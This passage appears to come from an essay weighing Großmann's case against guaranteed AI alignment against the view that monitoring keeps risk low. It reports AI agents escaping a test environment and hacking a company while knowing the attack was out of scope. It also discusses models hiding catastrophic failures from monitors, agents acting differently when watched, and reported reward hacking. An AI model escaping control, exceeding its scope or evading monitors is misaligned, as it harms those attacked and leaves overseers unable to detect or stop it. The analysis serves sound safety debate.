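The weaker claims can still be hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and good benchmark scores may only show that training taught a model to do well on the benchmarks. A claim would be easier to check if it specified a kind of failure, a maximum rate, the conditions of use and a way of counting. For example, a developer could claim that a model attempts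 unauthorised access in at most one in a million coding sessions.

### What the theorems imply for these claims

Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended use, partly because of the hardness and undecidability theorems on verification. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results don't make every system hard to check. But he considers worst-case analysis the appropriate test for a general guarantee, because such a guarantee has to cover rare and difficult situations.

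That is a good argument against a universal certificate, which neither company claims to have, but a weaker one against a claim that one model's risk is low under particular safeguards. Großmann's other main argument, that rare failures accumulate when people use a system millions of times, applies directly to such claims and doesn't depend on complexity theory.

He adds that failures can spread from one system to others, and that competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment. Suppose a task uses 10,000 agents, each with a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong on its own. If they fail independently, one agent goes wrong on average, but if the others all copy the first to fail, the whole group goes wrong 63% of the time. This kind of copying may have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company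 Hugging Face. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack as outside the intended scope but continued, partly because its peers were doing it.

The opposing view is that approximate alignment is enough if people monitor the system and can stop it. Worst-case theorems don't describe the networks that training produces. Checking neural networks is NP-hard, for example, but verification tools still solved 94% of competition problems. Society also doesn't require perfection from other useful technologies. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, a monitor stops 99% of the failures, and one in 100,000 of those that get through is catastrophic. With a billion uses a day, ten failures a day get through, and a catastrophe occurs about once every 27 years. A better monitor or a less powerful model would reduce the risk further, and neither requires finding the optimal policy.

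This reasoning is sound, but the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. If the monitor catches 99% of ordinary failures but misses all the catastrophic ones, perhaps because a capable model hides them, the same system causes a catastrophe about every 100 days. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew someone was watching. Even if the theorems don't describe trained language models, those models may still be hard to verify. The transformers in the verification competition were tiny, and tools still failed on many of them.

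Having many failures doesn't by itself make a system unacceptable either, because small, reversible failures may together do less harm than one large one. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning they caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures. The collection also doesn't count successful uses, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

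Großmann also argues that individually aligned systems can behave badly as a group. In one study he cites, teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that no such study has shown that each agent was perfectly aligned. Supporters of monitoring can reply that developers should test and monitor the whole group. Großmann answers that the group will interact with people and institutions, so the same problem returns at a larger scale.

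The two sides agree more on practice than on terminology. Großmann recommends continuous monitoring and readiness to respond to harm instead of one-time certification, and OpenAI's plan also relies on monitoring and rapid response. They differ more on how much reassurance a good record should provide. Großmann argues that institutions should invest now in withstanding AI failures, because neither a good record nor an approved safety case will prevent all of them.
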